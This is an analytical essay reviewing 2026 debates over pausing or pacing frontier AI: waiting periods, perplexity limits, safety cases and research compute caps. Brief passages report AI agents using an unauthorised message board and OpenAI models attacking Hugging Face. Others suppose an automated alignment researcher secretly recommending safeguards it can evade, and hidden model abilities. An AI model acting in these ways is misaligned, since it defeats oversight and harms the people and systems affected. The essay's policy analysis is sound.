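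Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if we are six model generations away from losing control, waiting 14 days after each one delays the disaster by 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days each time delays it by roughly 12 to 18 months. Häggström believes that anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it, without waiting for others. But his principle assumes that stopping would cause a delay, which Alexander doubts.

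Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects instead that Plan C amounts in practice to the openly nationalist argument for racing, since in both cases people decide that they are the good side and must reach powerful AI first. Alexander himself once praised "asymmetric weapons", such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, but racing works equally well for anyone with enough chips. If two sides each trust only themselves with powerful AI, both will race, and at least one of them will be wrong.

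Alexander replied that he favours bargains from which everyone gains. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as preferring a mutual pause that includes governments, followed by a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepted that those companies might not agree. This answers the charge that he wants a race, but not Buterin's practical objection, because under Plan C companies would still race until the point when stopping is most urgent and they have the most to lose by stopping.

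Mowshowitz concedes that a global pause may fail and that the world as a whole should prepare for that, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks reasonable forms of stopping unilaterally would probably help even under Plan C. He also argues that resignations do raise awareness, and that the two sides differ less in practice than it first appears.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It defines the pause in whatever way suits it, moves the affected staff to alignment and products, and resumes if others don't follow.

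The lead calculation suggests that a leading country could make such a pause and stay ahead. If American developers six months ahead of China stopped for three months, they would still have a three-month lead when they resumed. If half of China's progress came from copying them, the remaining lead would be four and a half months. A company less than a month ahead of its nearest American rival would risk more, and might have to limit its pause to a week or two.

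Irving also disputes that promising to pause if others do is easier for a company than simply pausing. To keep such a promise, the company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have stopped or are about to, and he doubts that companies tend to act on evidence like that. Anthropic's offer in June was a promise of this kind. A short pause with a fixed end date would reveal more about its rivals' intentions, because they would have to respond to something it had already done.

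## Is alignment research the real bottleneck?

Many alignment-first authors think the bottleneck is knowing how to make powerful AI systems do what their developers intend. A limit on compute does not produce that knowledge by itself, so a slowdown is worth having only if someone uses the time well.

AI developers and alignment-first authors who give compute limits a secondary place argue that an AI system will be safe only if its developers solve some hard technical problems, such as detecting when a model is deceiving them. They say researchers learn most about a problem from models capable enough to have it, and they expect AI systems to do more of the research as they improve. A year's delay just before models become dangerous would therefore allow far more alignment research than a year's delay while they are weak. If people make one unit of progress a year, and AI systems later raise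 that to ten, a year's delay early on adds a tenth as much progress as a year's delay later.

Someone who accepts all of this can still want a compute limit, but would want it to start late. Whether that justifies leaving limits out of a plan depends on how long the research will take and whether anyone will be able to slow down when the limit is due to start.

### Why not in 2023?

Amodei used part of this argument in September to explain why a pause had made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compared slowing down to study their alignment with experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He wrote that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

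Nora Belrose had made a similar case in 2023 in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Belrose argued that alignment research works by trial and error, with researchers watching what a model does, deciding what to correct, and changing the model. A pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well.

Later events support this. When about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on an unauthorised message board in 2026, researchers got a failure to study that GPT-4 could hardly have produced. But extra time also helps with work that doesn't require a capable model. Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure chips, which would let inspectors check what a data centre is doing, would take three to five years to develop. That work could have begun without a halt to training, but a pause would have given it a better chance of finishing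 before models became dangerous.

The same reasoning now favours slowing down, because today's models are worth studying. MIRI's draft treaty would leave them legal, so alignment researchers could keep working on the models Amodei values. He could reply that next year's models will teach researchers more. But that will be true every year, so anyone who gives this reason for delaying a slowdown also has to say when the danger of a stronger model outweighs what researchers would learn from it.

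### What piles up during a pause

Belrose also worried that a pause would create an overhang. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods, so progress might jump when the pause ended.

Suppose models become useful for alignment research in 12 months and dangerous in 36. Developers pause for 12 months, starting either now or in month 30. Afterwards they either return to their old speed or go twice as fast until they are where they would have been without the pause.

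| | Models become useful (month) | Models become dangerous (month) | Months of useful research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| Pause now, then old speed | 24 | 48 | 24 |
| Pause now, then double speed | 18 | 36 | 18 |
| Pause in month 30, then old speed | 12 | 48 | 36 |
| Pause in month 30, then double speed | 12 | 45 | 33 |

In this example, an early pause followed by a full catch-up is worse than no pause, because dangerous models arrive on the same date and researchers have six fewer months to work with useful ones. A late pause adds at least nine months, even if developers go twice as fast afterward.

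In a comment on *AI pause will likely backfire*, one reader argued that progress may return only gradually and partially to its old trend after a pause, in which case powerful AI would still arrive later.

The size of the overhang also depends on the type of limit. A ceiling on single training runs lets companies keep buying chips, and they could use them all in one enormous run on the day the ceiling ended. MIRI's draft partly avoids this problem, at a much higher cost, by restricting chip-making and research into better methods. Under a research compute cap, the chips would be busy serving customers, but a company could switch them back to research quickly. Overhang is a good objection to a limit that ends all at once, but it is a weaker one if a regulator raises the cap in steps, say from 15% to 20% and then to 25%, because this could reduce the jump.

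### Carlsmith's case for brakes

Most of Joe Carlsmith's series is about alignment, but he doesn't treat alignment research as a substitute for slowing down. His plan depends on all three of safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. Without risk evaluation, a developer doesn't know when to stop, and without restraint, it can't stop even if it knows that its safety methods have fallen behind. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, published in March 2026, Carlsmith accepts that AI systems may do most or all of the alignment work, but says it still matters how much time they have. He thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this point. In his view, if they admit that humanity would survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, and still rule out slowing down, they are planning to die in those scenarios.

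Delay has costs too. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people alive now. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives, then some people die in every year of delay whom it could have saved. Another year of delay is worth it only if:

fall in AI risk over the year > other risk during the year that safe superintelligence would remove

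Bostrom puts the second quantity at 2.5% a year. Carlsmith prefers 0.75%, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. For civilisation as a whole, he uses 0.1%, a rough figure for the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

If the risk of an AI catastrophe starts at 20% and research removes a quarter of the remaining risk each year, the risk falls by 5 percentage points in the first year, 3.75 in the second, about 2.8 in the third and 2.1 in the fourth. Delay is then worthwhile for three years at Bostrom's figure, seven at Carlsmith's figure for individuals, and fourteen at his figure for civilisation. Carlsmith himself is less exact. He thinks at least a few years of restraint would probably be worth it under ideal conditions, and perhaps many more, though he notes that the other risks could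 grow during the delay.

The value of delay depends less on the starting risk than on how fast research reduces it. If research achieved nothing, delay would be worthless even at a 99% risk of disaster. The claim that alignment is the bottleneck is right to that extent. But research and restraint are complements, because restraint gives researchers more time, and faster research makes that time more valuable.

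Carlsmith regards compute as one of the more promising levers because few suppliers make advanced chips, but he expects better algorithms to limit how long it works. Using Ho's older estimate that compute needs halve every eight months, he calculates that a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. At Ho's newer best guess of a tenfold improvement each year, these times fall to one year and two years. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could still hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, and that those years would matter most for alignment research.

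He wants a system of restraint that applies at every new level of capability, rather than a single pause after which everyone races again. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes a neutral body that would approve the next step once a developer had shown that it was safe. This is hard to do between rivals. An American company that wanted approval from an international body would have to show its methods to the staff, some of whom might pass them to a secret Chinese project. People who prefer safety tests seldom mention that a crude ceiling in FLOP has the advantage of revealing much less, because inspectors would need to know how large a training run was but not why its developer thought it safe.

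### Can AI systems do the alignment research?

The case for waiting relies on AI systems becoming good alignment researchers before they become dangerous. Carlsmith thinks automated research is very important because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. But Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research nebulous.

AI systems will probably help more with some alignment problems than with others. An agent trying to make a small model less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) can measure sycophancy, change something and measure again. Nobody can measure whether a proposal would keep a superintelligence under control. If AI systems can generate a thousand proposals but can't rank them, people will have to read them, and the pace will again depend on a few human experts. The automated researchers would also have to be trustworthy,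 because one secretly working against its developers could recommend safeguards it knew how to evade. Carlsmith singles out making automated alignment researchers safe as a goal worth serious effort.

AI also speeds up the research that makes models dangerous, and METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Suppose that dangerous models are four years away at the old pace, and that alignment researchers make one unit of progress a year, and so complete four units before then. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, dangerous models arrive in two years, and alignment researchers still complete four units. If AI instead speeds up alignment research only 1.5-fold, because so little of it has a score to measure progress by, they complete three units in those two years.

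If a research compute cap then halves the speed of capabilities research, dangerous models are again four years away, and alignment researchers complete six units. Automated research is therefore a reason to want such a cap, unless AI helps alignment much more than it helps capabilities. But the cap has to leave alignment researchers enough compute, and Larsen and Dean's broad definition of capabilities research would include some alignment work too.

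### One year or ten?

Amodei wrote in November that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". He rejects the idea that developing AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds, and he wrote in his September essay that one or two extra years would be enough to make a large difference.

The AI Futures Project disagrees about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks the world needs many years of slower progress, and doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the work. The project's preferred plan, which its leader Daniel Kokotajlo describes in an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), would replace the race with about a decade of slower, more open development.

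Much of this disagreement could depend on how much of the research can run in parallel. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose the remaining work would take people 20 years. If AI systems can do 90% of it a hundred times faster but can't speed up the rest, it takes 2.2 years, which is close to Amodei's figure. If they can speed up only half of it, it takes about 10 years, which is close to the AI Futures Project's. Nobody has measured how much of the work AI can speed up.

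Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expect to need longer still. They doubt that people at today's level of intelligence can solve alignment, and want to use the time to make some people more intelligent first. Carlsmith thinks it would take more than a decade to enhance biological brains and for the enhanced researchers to then do the work.

The good behaviour of current models doesn't settle the matter. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks most of them are pretty well aligned, and would probably trust Claude 3 Opus's ideal values over a typical human's. But he is still very worried about future models (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025). Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told an interviewer in June that the companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will survive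 the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence (Reed, 2026).

The belief that alignment is the bottleneck explains why a plan leaves out compute limits only if its author also expects to solve alignment with almost no extra time. Someone who thinks alignment needs one more year could get it from a moderate limit, since Larsen and Dean expect their 15% cap to delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. Ten more years would call for something closer to MIRI's treaty, because no American lead over China is that long.

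### Waiting for the last moment

If time for alignment research is worth the most late in AI development, the best plan might be to race now and stop just before AI becomes dangerous. Scott Alexander uses this reasoning for his Plan C in *Against SURA* (2026), where he explains that companies that save their lead for the end can do alignment research with systems just short of superintelligence. He calls the plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can get a global pause in time.

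Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and was later head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, doubts that developers will be able to stop at the end. In November he told podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that superintelligence had perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers didn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026).

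Christiano nevertheless wants the first pause mainly for security. He argues that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from thieves. If a company built a dangerous system and then held it back, China could steal the system or the methods behind it, and slowing down would no longer help. An early pause to improve security would therefore keep a later pause viable. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, also stresses the interview's point that weak security makes it harder to stop even after a company has discovered that its systems are unacceptably dangerous.

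Security work is the best reply to the claim that early time is worth little. Researchers may learn less about alignment in 2026 than they would in 2028, but a year spent on security in 2026 could decide whether anyone can slow down in 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's proposal as a pause until both security and alignment are ready. The pause would apply to better algorithms, not to compute as such. But researchers need a great deal of compute to find better algorithms, so a strict cap on research compute would be one way to enforce it.

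MIRI's *The Closing Window* (2026) examines other world events and changes in AI development that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to. Better algorithms are an obvious candidate, because if governments wait until a dangerous model needs only a small cluster, few compute limits will be worth enforcing.

One political argument for waiting, however, is that a pause that seemed pointless could use up support that a later one would need. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a November conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, has the headline quotation "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agree that even 20% is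 high enough to need a serious plan.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people around her worry far too much about stopping at the wrong time. She considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. She also sees little risk that a halt would last extremely long, because people are unlikely to forget a technology with such large benefits. Her argument is persuasive if the danger is close, but it doesn't fully address the worry that a failed pause would discredit the next one.

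### Planning for a world without limits

Some authors may leave compute limits out of their plans because they don't expect to get them. Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, sorted possible strategies into Plans A to D by how much political will they require. The AI Futures Project uses similar letters, and its Plan A is an international slowdown. If China refuses, Plan B has the United States develop AI as slowly as it can without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down. Alexander's version of Plan C needs only a few companies to agree to pause, with no government involved. An author may write about Plan C because they think Plan A will fail.

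If these authors write little about limits because they think limits are unlikely to happen, they should still agree that limits would be good, and should write more about them when the politics improves. Alexander fits this well. He says that the chance of survival is highest under a global pause. By his account, people in AI safety thought such a pause very unlikely until about 2023, and put more effort into it after ChatGPT made the public pay attention to AI. He now thinks some of them have gone too far and are abandoning the fallback.

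Carlsmith, who offers more direct evidence, has the impression that many people who worry about AI safety are sceptical of work on restraint mainly because they think it "will never work". This is one person's impression, but he knows many of these people. It can't show why Bowman or Hobbhahn left limits out of their plans, since neither plan gives low odds of political success as the reason.

Carlsmith points out that low odds alone don't justify ignoring a measure, because its value depends on how much extra effort can change. Suppose a compute limit would cut the risk of disaster by 20 percentage points, and a campaign would raise the chance of getting it from 5% to 7%. The campaign would cut the risk by 0.4 points on average, even though it would probably fail. If the same money spent on alignment research would cut the risk by 0.3 points, the campaign is the better choice. The real figures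 could easily favour alignment research instead. Seth Herd and a writer called cousin_it debated how to divide money between the two, and reported in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026) that each had convinced the other on many points.

Low expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Carlsmith warns that countries make cooperation less likely when they assume their rivals will never cooperate. Something similar could happen in domestic policy, because officials who find no compute limits in the plans of leading alignment researchers may conclude that the experts see no need for them.

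Political support for compute limits is hard to judge in 2026. More than 1,000 AI company employees asked the American government to help develop ways to slow AI down. In August, *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* judged a pause or slowdown relatively likely, because the public had been against AI for some time and researchers and decision-makers were growing more worried. But its author also thinks the public opposes AI mainly for bad reasons. People who dislike AI because of jobs or electricity bills might prefer a tax or a ban on new data centres to a cap on research, so public hostility to AI is weak evidence of support for compute limits.

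Supporters of limits have had less encouragement from Washington. The White House accord is voluntary, and the super PACs that oppose state AI laws helped defeat Alex Bores in his primary. After Amodei published his principles for a law, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic. According to Parekh, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. That may improve the chances of AI legislation, though Trump could still veto it.

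Carlsmith thinks it fairly likely that the United States will eventually pass AI regulation with real force, but he is much more doubtful about international restraint. Political pessimism is therefore a better reason to leave out a treaty like MIRI's than to leave out a cap on American companies' research compute.

The prospect that Congress would refuse a compute cap does little to explain why Amodei left one out. His proposed law would let the government block the training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and he keeps asking for it despite its poor reception. For that to be his reason, he would have to think legislators are more willing to let officials stop a company's training altogether than to limit the share of its chips it uses for research.

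## Why do the developers' own slowdown plans limit other things?

By late 2026 the leading developers had said they wanted slower progress, and some had begun to say what they would limit. Their choices help test the explanations for leaving out compute limits. A company worried mainly about better algorithms should want a limit that still works as algorithms improve, while one worried mainly about cheating should want whichever limit is easiest to check.

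Four measures were under discussion in November. Anthropic had adopted its 14-day waiting period. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Others wanted a safety case for each new model, an argument that would convince auditors the model is safe. Larsen and Dean, who do not work for a developer, had proposed their cap on research compute.

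| Measure | What it limits | How it slows progress | How a company could game it | What it costs the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use of the newest model in research | Researchers work with an older, weaker model | Split one big upgrade into several small ones | Slower research, but no loss of chips or sales |
| Perplexity limit | How well a new model predicts text | Basic training can't improve until the limit moves | Make a model's score look worse than its abilities | No stronger base models, and rivals see its scores |
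| Safety case | Models that auditors don't accept as safe | Development stops until the auditors are satisfied | Mislead the auditors or wear them down | Anything from paperwork to a long halt |
| Research compute cap | Share of chips used for capabilities research | Fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers | Use outside chips or relabel research | Slower research, but more chips for customers |

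### Fourteen days with the old model

Once Anthropic has trained a model that pushes the frontier forward, its researchers must wait two weeks before they use that model to help develop later ones, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Under this rule, Anthropic can still sell the model or use it for alignment and security work. Amodei's proposed law would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

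Amodei wants to draw a line somewhere within recursive self-improvement. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters data or to speed up the calculations on their chips. At the other, a model might one day build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which Amodei thinks would be dangerous for any company to allow. According to The Straits Times, he says that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

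Research continues during a waiting period, so a wait can delay progress by much less than its full length. Suppose a new model would let a company do research 20% faster than its last one. In a 14-day wait, the company does work with the old model that the new one would have finished in a little under 12 days, so it loses just over two days. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the company loses seven days. A waiting period therefore slows progress more when AI does more of the research, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it. Häggström's figure of 84 days for six waits is too high for most purposes because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait.

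These small losses add up because slower research also delays the next model. In Lifland's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027 delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland calls the shorter wait "non-negligible" and likes the idea in general, but wants a much longer wait.

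His estimates assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, which he says is generous. Amodei's wording covers only a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company that improved its model slightly every week might never release one that counted as significantly better than the last, and so could keep using each version in its research immediately. The rule needs a fixed point of comparison, such as the best model the company had three months earlier. A 14-day wait also might not delay a company that would have spent two weeks testing the model anyway.

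### A limit on how well a model predicts

Perplexity comes from the way developers train a language model in the first place. The model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its log-perplexity is the average of its errors:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one-half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2, as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens each time.

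In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a huge amount of text well. If so, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, should track general ability no matter how much of the research AI systems do. OpenAI published its own models' scores to start a comparison, and Pachocki acknowledges that this shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

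The scores cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on OpenAI code that they had not seen in training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI needs about seven weeks to cross that range at the new rate, compared with about eleven months at the old one.

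Pachocki wants developers to commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

A perplexity limit has an advantage over a ceiling in FLOP because it automatically allows less compute as algorithms improve, so nobody has to estimate how fast they are improving. If a developer needs 10^27 FLOP to reach the limit this year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed tenfold by next year, the developer will then reach it with 10^26 FLOP. Tenobrus, a commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity to compute for a similar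 reason, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

The advantage disappears after pre-training. Reasoning training can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text, and Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his idea. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think companies' existing base models may be good enough for further post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could probably build something smarter without crossing the limit.

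Comparing companies is also hard. David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same text, and their errors each add up to 1,040. One divides the text into 1,300 tokens and scores 0.80. The other divides it into 1,600 and scores 0.65, so only the second has crossed a limit of 0.70. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared set of test texts, but to solve this problem the tester would also have to average the errors over characters or words instead of tokens.

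A company could also cheat by making its model's score worse. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that gives any token containing the letter Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company might find subtler ones, such as training on unusual data that worsens the score. Some changes would be hard to classify as cheating, because a company can have good reasons to train its models to do something other than predict the next token. Auditors would need to examine the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden.

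Larsen and colleagues also worry about an overhang of better training methods that companies had found but couldn't yet fully use. They would still welcome the proposal as it stands, because a weak common standard could be improved later. But they think other measures would work better, and they would like this one much more if it also restricted research into better basic training.

### Waiting for a convincing argument

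Alignment-first authors have good reason to like safety cases, which hold back a model only if nobody can show that it is safe. A company that makes progress on alignment can therefore move faster, whereas a compute cap slows careful and careless companies equally. The capability thresholds in Amodei's November principles have the same attraction.

Westover thinks this would be a bad way to pace AI development even if the auditors never made a mistake. He imagines a magic box that always correctly indicates whether deploying a model would do direct harm. A company that followed the box's verdicts could still discover better and better methods and keep them on computers that a foreign government could break into. That government could then use the methods without checking the box. By the time the box flagged a model, the company might also have come too close to a dangerous one to stop in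 time.

He also worries about cooperation, because a company that promises to stop once things become dangerous is hard to believe, while one that slows down now has already given something up. If all the companies wait for the box, they may have to stop at short notice, with too little time to negotiate with China. They would also have a reason to avoid tests in which their models might behave badly, so the public would learn less about what the models can do.

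Real auditors would not have a magic box, and Westover expects them to make unprincipled judgements. They might also favour some companies over others for reasons unrelated to safety. He accepts that they might also stop development for too long.

These objections are strong against relying on safety cases alone, but weaker against giving a government the power to stop a model that looks dangerous. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, but he supports that power because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

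Westover's preferred stopgaps limit both models and compute. He suggests barring companies from using models less than six months old in AI research, or any model made after January 2026. Although he criticises the industry's plans, his six-month rule is much like Anthropic's, with a delay about thirteen times as long. He also suggests limiting the compute companies use for such research, perhaps to zero or to 10% of what they use at the end of 2026.

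### Fewer chips for research

In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the cap on research compute cuts capabilities work from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. Research accounts for 64 of those 66 percentage points before the cap and 19 of the 20 after it, and the rest is customer traffic that the company later trains on. Research that doesn't add capability, which includes much safety work, rises from 4% of the company's compute to 11%.

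Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that gives a rough idea of how much a cap slows research. It comes from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A cap that cut research from 64% of compute to 15% would reduce research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's human and AI researchers could still work as before, progress would fall to about 52% of its old speed. But AI researchers run on the same chips, so the cap could also reduce research labour. If labour fell by the same factor, progress would drop to about 23% of its old speed. The actual slowdown would probably be somewhere in between, and it would start as soon as the cap took effect.

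Tadepalli applies the formula to METR's finding that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and Tadepalli argues that counting this added compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If that is right, restricting research compute would remove more of the acceleration than METR's figure implies.

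The cap gets looser over time, though, because it limits a share of a growing stock. If a company triples its chips every year, 15% of them will equal 64% of today's stock after about 16 months. The company will then be doing as much research as it does now, but less than it would have done without the cap. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete as growing in proportion to the growth of compute, so halving one growth rate halves the other. A fixed percentage cap lowers research compute once and then lets it grow as fast as before. On this reasoning, progress should eventually run about 16 months behind its old path and fall no further behind. The model rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, so it may be a poor guide to the period that most worries supporters of a cap.

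Larsen and Dean used another method and estimated a similar delay of about a year. They call that delay "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up a more lasting system. Westover's version would remain effective longer, because its limit, 10% of what a company spent at the end of 2026, does not rise when the company buys more chips.

Larsen and Dean worry most about two loopholes, outside chips and mislabelled research, and neither requires a deliberate lie. If capabilities research is rationed, people will tend to describe their work as safety research whenever it could count as either.

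Economist Li Gan questions whether safety work has to take its compute from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the company takes the extra compute for safety from its customers early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research reduces the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

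This result is awkward for supporters of a cap, but it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The regulator in Gan's model may not delay any new capability beyond a deadline, which rules out the long slowdowns that the AI Futures Project wants. The result also depends on how much safer a company can become by using more compute, and a 51% chance of catastrophe is still a bad outcome. Even so, Gan's rule is an option that the developers have not proposed. Larsen and Dean would give customers more compute, whereas Gan's rule would take some away from them and reduce the companies' revenue.

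### Block the model or ration the chips?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal deployment to moving compute away from research. A company could train a new model but might not be allowed to use it internally. Lifland and Dean (2026) note in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that he mostly discusses a system in which whether to block deployment depends on a risk assessment.

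The case for blocking is that it keeps the most dangerous model away from the work where it could do the most damage. A company under a 15% cap can still use its newest and least understood model for the research that remains. One of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased research model, and a compute cap would not have stopped OpenAI from using it. Under a complete block, auditors also don't have to decide which research counts as capabilities research, as they would under a waiting period that exempts safety work.

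Lifland and Dean set the risk assessment aside and compare compute caps with lags and freezes. A lag lets a company use a model for AI research only if the model is at least a certain number of months old, or is no more capable than one that is. A freeze bars the company from using any model above a chosen level of capability for that research. They rate compute caps as about as good as lags and freezes or slightly better, but say they could easily change their minds. Politics aside, they would combine a cap, which would slow research immediately, with a lag or freeze, which would bring longer-term, structural benefits. If one were much easier to get, they would push for that one.

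On the first day, a three-month lag sets a company back only by the difference between its best model and the one it had three months earlier, which is small if models are improving slowly. If AI later does most of the research and models improve quickly, a three-month-old model may be far behind, and the lag will slow research a lot. A percentage cap has its full effect on the first day and then loosens as the company buys chips. Each measure is therefore strongest when the other is weak, which makes combining them more attractive than the near-tie between them suggests.

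Dean rates a rival measure almost as highly as a cap, and his view carries some weight because he helped write the proposal for the cap. Hubinger works for Anthropic, which chose waiting periods, but the block he favours could last as long as the risk does, which might delay the company by far more than 14 days.

The exchange also shows why the estimated delays are a poor way to rank the measures. They compare a strict version of one, a 15% cap that gives a year's delay, with a mild version of the other, a wait of 60 to 90 days that gives two months. A company that had to use six-month-old models would be delayed by more than two months, and one that could spend 40% of its compute on research would be delayed by less than a year. The number a developer picks is therefore a better sign of how serious it is than the measure it chooses.

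### Which limit could pass?

Leicht sorts the options into three groups by their politics. Input limits reduce the resources available for AI development, as a research compute cap would. Safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they continue. Speed limits restrict how much progress developers can make at a time, which is roughly what a series of perplexity limits would do. (Amodei uses "speed limit" for his waiting period.) Leicht thinks a lasting system would have to use all three in sequence.

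Leicht says input limits are the most popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, created some excitement by suggesting that Meta might shift more of its compute from research to serving customers. Leicht sees a similar idea in David Sacks's recent doubts about recursive self-improvement, which he takes to mean that companies should use more compute for great products and less for something they may not be able to control. Leicht's main complaint about input limits is that they seem fairly easy to game.

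Sacks had spent the autumn accusing Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competition. If even he might accept less compute for research, a cap could have a better chance in Washington than rules that let officials judge which models are safe. Leicht argues that someone can support pacing without supporting safety regulation. Slower progress gives people who defend computer systems time to catch up, and it may spare the industry a harsher crackdown later.

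Leicht also expects politicians to try to slow AI development soon, with or without a deal with China. If nobody offers them a clever method, he thinks they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a company or two, banning new models or ordering companies to use all their compute to serve customers. A developer that expected this would have a reason to propose a milder plan first, and a 60-day wait is much milder than any of those.

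### Reading the developers' choices

Doubts about verification do not explain well why OpenAI and Anthropic chose these two limits, since neither is likely to be the easiest to check. Checking a waiting period requires most of the same compute records as checking a compute cap, and checking a perplexity limit requires letting auditors read a company's training methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

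Competition law also looks like a weaker explanation, at least for OpenAI. Pachocki proposes that rival companies jointly commit not to build better base models until they reach a milestone, even though subscribers had already sued over a similar agreement in September. A compute cap imposed by Congress would carry much less legal risk.

The worry about better algorithms helps explain why Pachocki chose perplexity, which accounts for better training methods, unlike a ceiling in FLOP. It does little to explain why Amodei prefers a wait to a research compute cap, because a cap also slows the search for better algorithms.

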